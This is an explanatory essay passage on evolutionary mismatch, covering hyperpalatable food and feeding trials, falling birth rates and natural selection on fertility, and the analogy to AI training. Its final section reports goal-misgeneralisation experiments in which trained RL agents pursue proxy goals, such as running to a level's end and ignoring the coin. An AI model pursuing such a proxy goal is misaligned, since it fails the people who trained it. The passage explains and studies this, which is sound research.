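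The cuckoo's own interests also limit the exploitation, because a chick gains nothing from begging that exhausts its foster parents before it can feed itself. A bottle that attracts beetles has no such limit and can keep attracting a beetle until the beetle dies. But the hosts' error is harder to correct, because hosts that began to reject odd eggs soon selected for cuckoos whose eggs matched theirs more closely, whereas a redesigned bottle does not evolve to attract beetles again.

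A signal that evolved to exploit one species can also affect others by accident. Cuckoo calls evolved to work on regular hosts, so their effect on a blackbird in America or a barn swallow in China is largely a by-product.

Game theorists usually look for a stable outcome to such contests, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) argue that evolution often doesn't reach one, because new ways to manipulate a response keep appearing. They think people are especially vulnerable to manipulation, since cultural innovations appear much faster than genetic ones.

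## People and hyperpalatable food

Food companies keep the products that sell and drop the rest, so the food on sale comes to fit human tastes, much as cuckoo calls came to fit the feeding rules of reed warblers. Those tastes are far older than the products. Yong and colleagues describe the liking for sweetness as an if–then rule to eat food immediately if it tastes sweet. The rule worked when food was scarce, because sweetness meant ripe fruit or another rich source of energy that would soon be gone. A liking for fat and salt was useful too, because fat is an even denser source of energy and the body needs salt to keep its fluids in balance. Someone who follows the same rules in a supermarket can overeat every day.

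Manufactured food also combines these ingredients in ways that are rare in nature. The Brazilian obesity association's *Position statement on nutrition therapy for overweight and obesity* says that no natural unprocessed food is high in both sugar and fat, but milk is an exception. Fat supplies about half the calories in human milk, and sugar about two fifths. After weaning, though, our ancestors would seldom have eaten anything rich in both unless somebody had mixed it.

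### What makes a food hyperpalatable

Researchers used to call foods "hyperpalatable" without defining the term precisely, often just listing fast food and sweets. *Hyper-Palatable Foods* (Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan, 2019) replaced the lists with numerical thresholds. A solid food counts as hyperpalatable if it passes both thresholds in any row of this table.

| Combination | Thresholds | Examples |
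|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | Over 25% of calories from fat; sodium at least 0.30% of weight | Bacon, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | Over 20% of calories from fat; over 20% from sugar | Cake, ice cream |
| Starch and sodium | Over 40% of calories from carbohydrate other than sugar and fibre; sodium at least 0.20% of weight | Crackers, popcorn |

To find the thresholds, the researchers collected 75 foods that earlier publications had described as especially palatable. Two of them separately looked for groups of foods with similar nutrients and noted the lowest levels in each. The resulting thresholds covered 70 of the foods, leaving out jam, gummy bears, liquorice, hard candy and fruit snacks, which have plenty of sugar but hardly any fat or salt.

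By this definition, 62% of the 7,757 foods in a database representing the American food supply are hyperpalatable. No raw fruit, meat or fish qualifies, but carrots glazed with sugar and butter do, as do 80% of the products labelled as reduced in fat or calories. In *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data*, Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025) found that hyperpalatable products in 17 countries exceeded the thresholds by 70% to 229%.

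The definition of hyperpalatable food is based on what a food contains, not how much people enjoy it. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, a 2026 critique, calls the idea circular because researchers label nutrient combinations linked to overeating as hyperpalatable, then use that palatability to explain the overeating. In a Finnish study, *Nutritional Intelligence?*, 62 people rated pictures of familiar snacks, and the hyperpalatable ones did not dominate the ratings. Rating pictures is a weak substitute for tasting the food, but the result is a reason not to treat the definition's thresholds as a measure of pleasure.

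"Ultra-processed" refers to how a food is made. In the NOVA classification, which Brazil uses in its dietary guidelines, ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations of cheap ingredients and additives with little whole food in them. They include mass-produced bread and most breakfast cereals. A home-made butter cake can be hyperpalatable without being ultra-processed, while a boiled sweet is usually the reverse. But the two categories overlap heavily. *Nutrients or processing?* analysed 2,665 British food items and found that 47% were hyperpalatable, and that about four fifths of those were also ultra-processed.

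### The feeding trials

The main experiments have compared diets by how processed they are, not by how palatable they are. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which ten men and ten women lived in a hospital research ward for 28 days. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered each person about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. They closely matched the two diets' meals for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and sodium.

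People ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other. In the second week of each diet, the difference in intake was still 459 kilocalories a day. This difference may depend on the menu, however. Each person spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured energy use, and on those days the researchers served meals that they did not serve on other days. People ate almost the same amount on both diets on chamber days.

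Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial called UPDATE, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*. They recruited 55 overweight or obese adults in England, nine tenths of them women, and delivered all their food to their homes. Each participant was to spend eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, with a four-week break between them. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating.

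People lost weight on both diets, 1.05% of their body weight on the ultra-processed one and 2.06% on the other. Ultra-processed food therefore does not always cause weight gain. But these people already got about two thirds of their calories from it, and in the trial they ate a healthier selection of it, so the results do not show what would happen to someone who had eaten very little of it before.

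Other trials are small and short. In one by Hamano and colleagues (2024), which Dicken and colleagues summarise, people spent a week on each diet and gained 1.1 kilograms more on the ultra-processed one. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a 2026 review, slightly overstates the consistency of the evidence when it concludes that the trials agree on harmful short-term effects on energy intake and weight. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, also from 2026, describes a trial by Preston and colleagues in which 43 young men spent three weeks on each diet. Their energy intake did not differ significantly between the two. Their weight did, but only because they lost some on the unprocessed diet.

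### Obesity in 34 populations

People in rich countries are also less active than hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, which could explain why more of them are obese. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with measurements of 4,213 adults in 34 populations, ranging from Hadza hunter-gatherers in East Africa to Norwegians. The adults drank water containing rare isotopes, and the researchers calculated their energy use from how quickly the isotopes left their bodies.

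People in richer populations used more energy in total because they were bigger. Adjusted for body size, their energy use was about 6% lower than in the least developed populations, mostly because their bodies used less at rest. Differences in energy use could explain only about a tenth of the extra body fat that went with economic development. Lea and colleagues linked inactivity to heart disease, and it may still matter a great deal there, but it does not seem to explain most of the extra fat.

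McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the difference to people eating more and absorbing more of what they eat. They inferred this from energy use and stable body weights, without measuring meals. In the 25 populations with dietary data, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up more of the diet, even after adjustment for economic development. Body fat was not linked to meat consumption. These comparisons cover a single point in time, so they cannot establish that ultra-processed food caused the higher body fat.

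### Why people eat more

The measurements from Hall and colleagues' trial support several explanations for why people overate, and more than one may be right, but the researchers did not design the trial to answer that question.

One is energy density, the calories in each gram of food. The researchers matched the two diets on this only by counting the drinks, which contained dissolved fibre supplements. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more calories per gram. Counting everything they ate and drank, people consumed 1.36 kilocalories per gram on the ultra-processed diet and 1.09 on the unprocessed one. Someone who consumed 2,500 kilocalories a day on the unprocessed diet would therefore have taken in about 620 more from the same weight of the ultra-processed diet. The actual increase was smaller, so people probably ate slightly less by weight on the ultra-processed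 diet. This fits *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a reanalysis of the trial's meals which argues that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals and do not just eat a fixed amount.

People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 7 grams and 17 kilocalories a minute. Soft food needs less chewing, so a person can swallow a lot of it before feeling full. People whose eating speed differed most between the diets also tended to differ most in how much they ate. The correlation was moderate, and it could partly reflect hungry people eating quickly.

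Protein may matter too. Suppose that people keep eating until they have had a fixed amount of protein, P. If protein supplies a share p of the calories, they will eat

E = P / p

calories in total. The unprocessed diet offered 15.6% of its calories as protein and the ultra-processed one 14%, so the rule predicts about 11% more calories on the latter, or a little under 300 a day. Hall and colleagues' own calculation put the contribution of protein at half the observed gap at most. People did eat almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets. But if they were seeking protein, it is unclear why they did not simply choose more of the protein-rich foods on offer.

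After a meal, the gut detects nutrients and signals to the brain, which learns to value the flavours that came before them. Some researchers think ultra-processed food disrupts this system. In Hall and colleagues' trial, levels of PYY, a gut hormone that suppresses appetite, were higher after the unprocessed diet. Since people had eaten less and lost weight on that diet, the higher levels could be an effect of eating less as well as a cause.

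None of these explanations requires anyone to find the food exceptionally delicious. People in the trial rated the two diets about equally pleasant, and the 5-point difference on a 100-point scale could easily be chance. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* treats this as a failure to confirm the hyperpalatability explanation. The 2026 critique cites a review that concluded more broadly that "palatability affects what one eats but does not reflect how much one eats".

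The trial was a poor test of exaggerated taste, though. Hall and colleagues had matched the sugar, fat and sodium in the meals, which removed most of the difference that the hyperpalatability account depends on. They also asked for ratings after the first bite. Fazzino and colleagues suggest that hyperpalatable food stays pleasant for longer as a person eats it, and a rating after the first bite cannot test this.

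More importantly, the people in the ward did not choose their menus. Baerends and Drent recorded which of two eggs a gull took first, whereas Hall and colleagues recorded how much people ate of the food they were given. Exaggerated cues may explain what people buy, while energy density and softness explain how much they eat. The UPDATE trial offers slight support for this. Participants rated the flavour of the minimally processed diet lower, and all ten people who dropped out during a diet were on that one. Participants also liked its delivery and preparation less, so taste may not have been why those ten left.

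Overeating soft, calorie-dense food can be an evolutionary mismatch even without a supernormal stimulus. In the past, a meal's bulk and the time spent chewing it presumably matched its calories well enough for people to stop eating at the right point. A soft, dense meal provides less bulk and chewing for the same calories, so people stop too late, even if the food tastes no better than any other.

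### Harm to health and harm to reproduction

Obesity is known to harm health, but a mismatch in the strict sense requires lower fitness, and much of the disease that obesity causes comes after people have had their children. Obesity plausibly also reduces fertility, since it can disrupt ovulation. Preston and colleagues tested whether ultra-processed food impairs men's reproductive and metabolic health. Three weeks on a diet is long enough to look for changes in the body, but not to show whether the men would have fewer children.

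Any such harm has to be weighed against the reproductive benefits of plentiful food, because hunger also reduces fertility and kills children. McGrosky and colleagues found that adults in industrialised populations were taller and had more lean tissue, which they take as a sign that much of the extra energy goes into healthy growth. Birth rates in those populations are low, but contraception makes it very hard to tell what diet contributes. None of these studies has shown that hyperpalatable food lowers the number of surviving children people have, and the case for a mismatch is much stronger for health than for reproduction.

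### Knowledge, sweeteners and drugs

Unlike a gull with a dummy egg, people can read about what is wrong with their diets, but this has helped less than one might expect. According to Dicken and colleagues, fewer than one in a thousand British adults follow all of the official dietary advice, and 14 government obesity strategies in England since 1992 have had little success. Yet the people in UPDATE lost weight, without being told to, when researchers delivered food that followed the same advice. Changing the food people eat seems to work better than giving them advice, at least when the food is free and delivered to their homes.

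Some people do learn from experience. One contributor to an online discussion of these tastes described bingeing on sweets while trying to lose weight, feeling dreadful, and never wanting those sweets again. Northern quolls learned to avoid cane toads in much the same way. But ordinary overeating rarely makes anyone ill the same day, and weight gain comes too slowly to put people off a particular food.

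Calorie-free sweeteners are another possible correction. In their book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the sweetener sucralose as an example of behaviour that departs from what evolution selected for. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that evolution selected for reproduction, not for eating calories. If too much sugar harms fertility, a person who switches to diet soda moves closer to what evolution selected for. The reviewer adds that people have not developed a limitless appetite for sucralose, and nobody starves because of it.

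Both sides have a point because they use different standards. Sucralose separates sweetness from energy, but whether that lowers fitness depends on the circumstances. It would be harmful in a famine but may be helpful where food is abundant, provided the person does not make up the missing calories elsewhere.

Appetite drugs act on the person instead of the food. Semaglutide and similar drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after eating, so people feel full sooner and think about food less. They can cause substantial weight loss, though people often regain much of it when they stop. A stronger signal to stop eating should help whether people overeat because of the food's taste, its energy density or how fast they eat, so the drugs do not require an exact diagnosis. Neither sweeteners nor drugs alter the inherited taste for sugar and fat. Both are products of human knowledge,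 and people use them for health or appearance far more often than to have more children.

### Bear fat, honey and salt

Yudkowsky uses ice cream to illustrate how hard it would have been to predict what people would like to eat from how their tastes evolved. He used to say that it combined more sugar, fat and salt than any food in the ancestral environment. A reader pointed out that our ancestors could have poured honey over animal fat. Equal parts of honey and fat make a mixture of about 41% sugar and 50% fat, whereas ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Yudkowsky conceded the point but argued that it strengthened the example, because people ended up preferring a food that has less sugar and fat than the mixture and whose appeal depends on its being cold.

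In the book's version, aliens study human evolution and work out that people will crave energy-rich food and salt. They predict that people will enjoy raw bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, but they do not predict ice cream. Yudkowsky uses this story to argue that knowing how an AI was trained would not tell us what it will want.

A blogger tried the aliens' recipe. He ruled out raw bear fat because of parasites, so he bought a jar of rendered fat from a company in Vermont and served it with honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers at a writers' residency. He gave it 6 or 7 out of 10. About ten people came to try it, and six rated both the bear fat and ice cream in a survey. Two preferred the bear fat, three preferred ice cream and one gave both full marks. Both foods averaged 8.5.

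The tasters were not a fair sample, since most of them presumably knew the argument and had come to eat bear fat. Sceptics replied that a snack so good would already be on sale. Others pointed out that people might enjoy a cracker's worth of bear fat but feel sick after a bowl of it.

Defenders of the aliens answered that bears are impractical to farm because they are dangerous, breed slowly and eat food that would support far more cattle. Anyone who thought about mass production would therefore expect the fat to come from a domesticated plant-eater. Cream also mixes with water, which makes it easier to digest in quantity than pure fat. One reader suggested that maple-glazed bacon, already popular, comes close to the original prediction. The reply was that all this is much easier to see in hindsight, and that someone who thinks such tastes are predictable should predict one they don't already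 know about.

Much of the disagreement is about how specific the prediction has to be. Bear fat with honey and ice cream are both hyperpalatable by Fazzino and colleagues' thresholds. In an equal mixture of bear fat and honey, fat supplies about 73% of the calories and sugar the other 27%. In ice cream, fat supplies roughly half and sugar over two fifths. *The prevalence and co-occurrence of emulsifiers, thickeners and stabilizers in food products*, a survey of the Norwegian market, found that 64% of desserts and ice creams met the fat-and-sugar thresholds. The aliens therefore named the right general kind of food, but to predict ice cream specifically, they would also have needed to know about cattle, refrigeration and digestion.

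The aliens would have been wrong to assume that more sugar and fat is always better. Ghirlanda and Enquist's linear scorer would give the same wrong result, because its score never stops rising. In one experiment, people liked ice cream best at about 15% sugar and 15% fat, far below the levels in honeyed fat. Participants in the dispute have guessed that people evolved to reject food that is too sweet, and that cold dulls the sweetness enough to prevent this reaction. If so, the aliens would have had to know what puts people off as well as what attracts them.

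The tasting did not show which food people would choose if they had never heard of the argument. One commenter proposed two free public stalls, one with the best available ice cream and one with the bear fat mixture, and offered to bet that the ice cream would have the longer queue.

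## Contraception and falling birth rates

Contraception clearly reduces the number of children people have, while it is uncertain whether rich food does. Ancestors who wanted sex left more descendants than those who did not, even if they did not also want descendants. When people learned to prevent pregnancy, they still wanted sex but had fewer children. Nate Soares makes this argument in a passage that Jacob Cannell quotes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Soares writes that humans became able to reason about fitness, but instead of starting to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness, they invented condoms.

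Hardly anyone tries to leave as many descendants as possible, even when it would be easy. Few men seek out sperm banks, for instance, although a donor can have children with almost no effort.

A contraceptive works more like a calorie-free sweetener than a supernormal stimulus, because it removes a benefit without exaggerating any cue. In this case the benefit is reproduction itself.

### How far births have fallen

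In a country with low child mortality and no migration, the population holds steady if women have about 2.1 children each, known as the replacement rate. The European Union's fertility rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since its records began in 2001 (The Brussels Times, *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge*, 2026). If that rate lasted, each generation would be about 64% as large as the one before. The American rate is also the lowest on record, and Mann (2026), in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, reports that it would have fallen further if women over 30 had not been having more children.

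The world's average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2 (Geruso and Spears, 2026, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*). The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility is now probably below the replacement rate for the first time (quoted in Marginal Revolution, 2026, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*). Fernández-Villaverde dated the change to 2023 in an interview with Thompson (*The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*). The population can still grow for some decades because so many people are young. The two economists expect it to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

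Annual birth rates can exaggerate a fall if women are only having their children later, so Geruso and Spears also look at how many children women have over their lifetimes. Where that number has become low, it has not recovered. Government incentives can change annual rates substantially without changing the lifetime number much.

### The decline began before the pill

Birth rates in several countries began falling before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, modelled each country's birth rate as flat, then falling in a straight line, then flat again. They estimate that the decline began in 1884 in Great Britain, 1886 in Denmark and 1956 in Brazil. Britain's had finished by 1939. Estonia's decline started earlier, and Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century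 Estonia*, trace it to people born in the 1830s and 1840s. Fertility there was below replacement by the late 1920s.

Before modern contraceptives, couples could avoid pregnancy by withdrawal or abstinence, and Cannell notes that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old. Better contraceptives made small families easier to achieve, but something else must have made people want them. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner found that, at a given income, a country's birth rate was more likely to start falling if birth rates had already started falling in geographically or culturally close countries. This pattern seems to reflect the spread of an idea more than a response to new contraceptives.

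What people want also depends on circumstances. In Soviet Estonia, a young couple with a child had a better chance of getting a flat. Meitern and Hõrak give this as one reason fertility there rose in the late 1960s while it was falling in most of Europe.

Contraception lets people satisfy the sex drive without having children, but this does not fully explain falling birth rates. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed a second proxy, the drive for wealth and status. He argued that people evolved to balance the number of their children against these goals because wealth and status used to predict how many children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education and prospects. But nearly all children now survive, and few adults are too poor to have children, so this spending no longer leads to more descendants.

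### Do smaller families pay off later?

There is a rival explanation, in which small families are not a mistake at all. If each child in a small family does much better, the parents might end up with more descendants after several generations. Let n be the number of children and w(n) the number of grandchildren each child goes on to produce. The parents then have

n · w(n)

grandchildren. A family of two matches a family of four only if each of the two children has twice as many children as each of the four. The adaptive explanation needs w(n) to fall steeply enough, in this generation or a later one, for the total to peak at a small or middling n.

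According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many early studies of this idea were theoretical and did not examine how people behaved. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested it on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The study had data on how many children these people's parents had, and it used national registers to find the cohort's descendants up to the end of 2009. By then, essentially all of the cohort's grandchildren and many of their great-grandchildren had been born.

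Small families did bring social advantages. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and were much more likely to go to university. The benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. It lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren but shrank with each generation. Family size explained 2.0% of the variation in the children's education, 1.1% in the grandchildren's and 0.3% in the great-grandchildren's.

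These advantages did not lead to more descendants. Children from large families were somewhat more likely to die young, but Goodman and colleagues found no sign that large families harmed the survival, marriage or fertility of later generations.

Counting descendants is awkward when some of them are still children. Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated each cohort member's fitness as

W = Σ r · v,

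where the sum runs over all living descendants, r is the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild), and v is the number of further children the descendant can expect to have. A woman whose children have finished having children, and who has two grandchildren expected to have 1.6 each, would score 2 × 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.8.

W rose almost linearly with the number of children people had and did not level off even for the largest families, so w(n) can hardly have fallen. People in the cohort averaged 1.7 children, far fewer than would have given them the most descendants.

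By 2009, families of higher social position had fewer members in the youngest generation, mainly because they had been having children later. In the generation that was already complete, they had about as many members as other families. In these data, lower fitness was therefore associated with having a small family rather than with high status itself.

The study followed one cohort from one part of Sweden and had no genetic data. Because it was observational, it cannot rule out that people with many children were healthier or keener on family life in ways their children inherited. Small families could still be adaptive if their wealth helps their descendants most in famines and wars, which Sweden avoided during these decades. But nobody has shown that this advantage is big enough to make up for a large deficit in descendants.

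### Selection has not stopped

People who have more children still pass on more copies of their genes, and part of the difference in family size is genetic. *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023) used data on 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places in the genome linked to childlessness or number of children. Some also affect the timing of puberty or the age at first birth or menopause.

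Meitern and Hõrak measured selection on the timing of births among Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Among mothers with only primary education, those who had their first child one standard deviation earlier had larger families, by about 30% of the average for women their age. Among university-educated mothers, the figure was 14%. Yet university-educated women's average age at first birth rose from 24.4 for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. This rise was far too fast to be genetic, so social change outweighed selection for earlier births.

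Whether selection eventually wins depends on how strongly children take after their parents. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, put the heritability of family size, the share of its variation that is due to genes, at 0.2 to 0.4 in modern populations. Their model predicts a change per generation of

Δf = h² · (θ − f),

where f is average fertility, h² is the heritability, and θ is the size of the family that the average child grows up in. θ is larger than f because big families contain more children and childless people contribute none. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as Collins and Page assume, θ is exactly f + 1. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility should then rise by 0.3 children per generation. Starting from the EU's 1.34, it would return to replacement in about 75 years.

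So far, fertility has fallen instead. Collins and Page's central forecast was that by the end of the century European fertility would rise to 2.46 children per woman and world fertility would fall only to 2.21, but world fertility may already be below that. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that the model implies steadily rising fertility in every country that has completed its fertility decline, which is contrary to what happened in rich countries over the previous half-century.

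They also explain how a population can shrink even though some of its members have large families and tend to pass on the habit. Suppose that women of a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, but only 80% of the daughters stay in the group. Then

0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96,

and the group shrinks by 4% a generation unless enough outsiders join it. High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. Fertility declined in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries that Arenberg and colleagues examined, and it fell by about a fifth among religious Americans between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s.

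This argument refutes the claim that selection *must* restore growth, but it is less convincing as a forecast. A daughter who leaves a religious community completely still has half her mother's genes. On the blog Overcoming Bias, one of the two heritability researchers accepted that it is an open question whether fertility will rebound above replacement. He added that anyone who expects a permanent decline has to explain how culture can keep outpacing an effect that accumulates.

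A model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist suggests that low fertility lasts only if new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing, because selection favours people who want children despite the attractions of any given one. This could happen, since cultural innovations spread much faster than genes. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France the link between a woman's family size and her parents' fell by half between the generation of the late 1920s and that of the 1960s, though most studies elsewhere have not found such a weakening. The mismatch might correct itself within a century, or cultural change might keep renewing it for much longer.

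### Was fitness ever the target?

Writers on AI often cite falling birth rates as a warning that training an AI for some goal may not produce an AI that has it, because evolution selected humans for fitness and produced creatures that care about other things. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala disputes the premise that evolution selected humans for fitness. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and lets them reproduce more than dark ones. Each copy of the gene for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the genes' fitness, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. It would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness.

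Sotala thinks natural selection is similar. Soot from factories made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, so selection favoured dark ones, and when the air became cleaner it favoured pale ones again. On this view, selection acts on a changing list of traits, and there is no single thing for people to have drifted from. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. If some bushes grow trunks and shade their neighbours, trees take over, but a wood of trees shading one another may produce less fruit than the bushes did.

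One reply is that the breeder's taste determines which moths have high fitness, whereas in nature selection favoured dark moths *because* they survived and reproduced better on sooty trees. Survival and reproduction explain every switch of colour, so they are a better candidate for the selection criterion than either colour. This seems right, though it does not follow that any animal should represent fitness as a goal.

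Sotala also argues that sexual desire alone was never enough to leave descendants, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it. People also evolved to want children and to protect them, and they have always weighed these wishes against others. Some foragers kill newborns they can't support. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Children are a burden to foragers, who have smaller families than farmers, whose children work. Sotala cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to a forager's outlook. If so, people still weigh children against other things in the way they evolved to. In one survey that Sotala cites, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them.

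The decision to limit births now has a different result. A forager who can carry only one small child may lose both by trying to keep two, so limiting births could increase the number who survived. In the Swedish data, limiting births reduced the number of descendants. However small their families were, foragers must have replaced themselves on average over the long run, or they would have died out.

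A commenter on Sotala's essay similarly said that the argument is only that old drives now have different consequences, not that new drives appeared from nowhere. Sotala agreed, but he rejects the stronger claim that behaviour in a new environment departs so far from its original purpose that it becomes unrecognisable. Modern people still fall in love and look after their children, which counts against the stronger claim. But birth rates far below replacement are a large failure by the standard of fitness, even if every motive behind them is familiar.

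### Eight billion people

Cannell accepts fitness as the standard and argues that humans have done extraordinarily well by it. He puts the number of copies of human genes at more than 10,000 times what one would expect of a typical great ape. He adds that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, there should be traces of earlier species that became intelligent and then died out, and nobody has found any. He also notes that some people consciously want a long line of descendants, and that their genes would become more common if other motives for having children failed.

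His critics answer that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, not genes that increase the total. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 1% more offspring than non-carriers but lowers everyone's reproduction as it spreads. If non-carriers have W offspring, carriers have 1.01 · W, so the gene keeps spreading however low W falls, even if the population is heading for extinction. Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. The critics agree that such selection exists but think it is much weaker than selection among genes within a species.

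The more important objection is that past population growth does not show how many children people will choose to have when they have more control over the number. In Britain, the death rate began to fall in about 1793, roughly 90 years before the birth rate did. Populations grew so fast because people learned to keep their children alive before they began to have fewer. World population growth peaked at over 2% a year in the early 1960s and is now below 1%. Cannell's evidence does show that new abilities can increase fitness when they help people do something they want to do that also leaves descendants, such as saving a sick child. But when people gained the ability to choose how many children to have, they mostly chose to have fewer.

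Cannell's supporters reply that groups that have more children will replace groups that have few. That may happen, but selection would be correcting the failure after it had occurred, and the correction could be slow.

### Status as the better-learned goal

Some participants in the same debate think evolution was better at making people want status than at making them want fitness. What earns respect varies from skill in hunting to scholarship or a large online following, and no gene can specify these in advance. Yet people learn what their own society admires and spend decades planning how to get it. Attaching a lasting motive to something so abstract is impressive. But status was a proxy for fitness, so a robust desire for it doesn't count as success by that standard if it stops leading to descendants.

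If education is a rough guide to status, Meitern and Hõrak's figures show that status still works as a proxy for reproductive success among Estonian men but not among women. Women with a university education had 1.74 children on average, compared with 2.14 for women with only primary education. University-educated men had 1.98, compared with 1.64 for men with only primary education, although this gap is probably exaggerated because the register misses some fathers, who are more likely to be poorly educated.

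## Trained agents that pursue the wrong goal in a new setting

People who use contraception still pursue goals that evolution gave them, often very competently, but they have fewer children as a result. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a much simpler case in a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any.

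In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Software generated new levels, so the agent could not just memorise a route, and it learned to play well. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

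Such an agent still collects many coins, because they often lie in its path. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept running after missing it, so it may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, a hypothetical agent that cannot see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than that baseline, so it may have had a slight tendency to seek coins.

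### Why a few moved coins were enough

In the original training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour. Both goals therefore had the same average loss, and the loss did not distinguish between them. Levels with the coin elsewhere never appeared in training, so nothing in training constrained what the agent would do in them.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much better at pursuing the coin if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A rough calculation helps explain why so few were enough. Suppose that an agent that only runs right gets 55.5% of moved coins, like the baseline, and that one that seeks coins gets them all. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, running right costs

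0.02 × (1 − 0.555) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9% of the reward. In a population of animals, a gene with a 0.9% advantage would take roughly 800 generations to spread from one individual in a thousand to half of them. The agent in *CoinRun* trained for 200 million time steps, and no game lasts more than 1,000, so it played at least 200,000 games. In a run of that length, 2% is at least 4,000 games. A game is not a generation, but a weak pressure can clearly have a large effect if training lasts long enough. Robertson and Hutto's tiny ecological traps also exert a weak pressure, but a population of birds gets far fewer chances to respond to it.

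An agent can learn to seek coins even if training places them in only some positions. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level. The agent then sought coins anywhere in the level, including the first four fifths, where it had never seen one.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and made that region larger in steps. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep relying on a proxy during training even when the proxy is no longer a perfect guide to the reward.

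### Colours and keys

In another maze, the agent's target was a yellow diagonal line. The test offered it a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. Either choice was consistent with its training, so the preference for colour must have come from how the network processes images. The gulls that preferred green eggs to brown ones are a similar case, because natural selection had hardly constrained that choice.

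In an example closer to the human cases, an agent played a game with keys and chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it was always worth picking up another key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. In Kaplan's account of falling birth rates, people keep collecting wealth and status in much the same way.

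Langosco and colleagues also draw the comparison with evolution, noting that people care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. They expect training to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. They cite a 2010 study by Singh and colleagues in which agents with little experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained to pursue a proxy than when trained on that reward directly.

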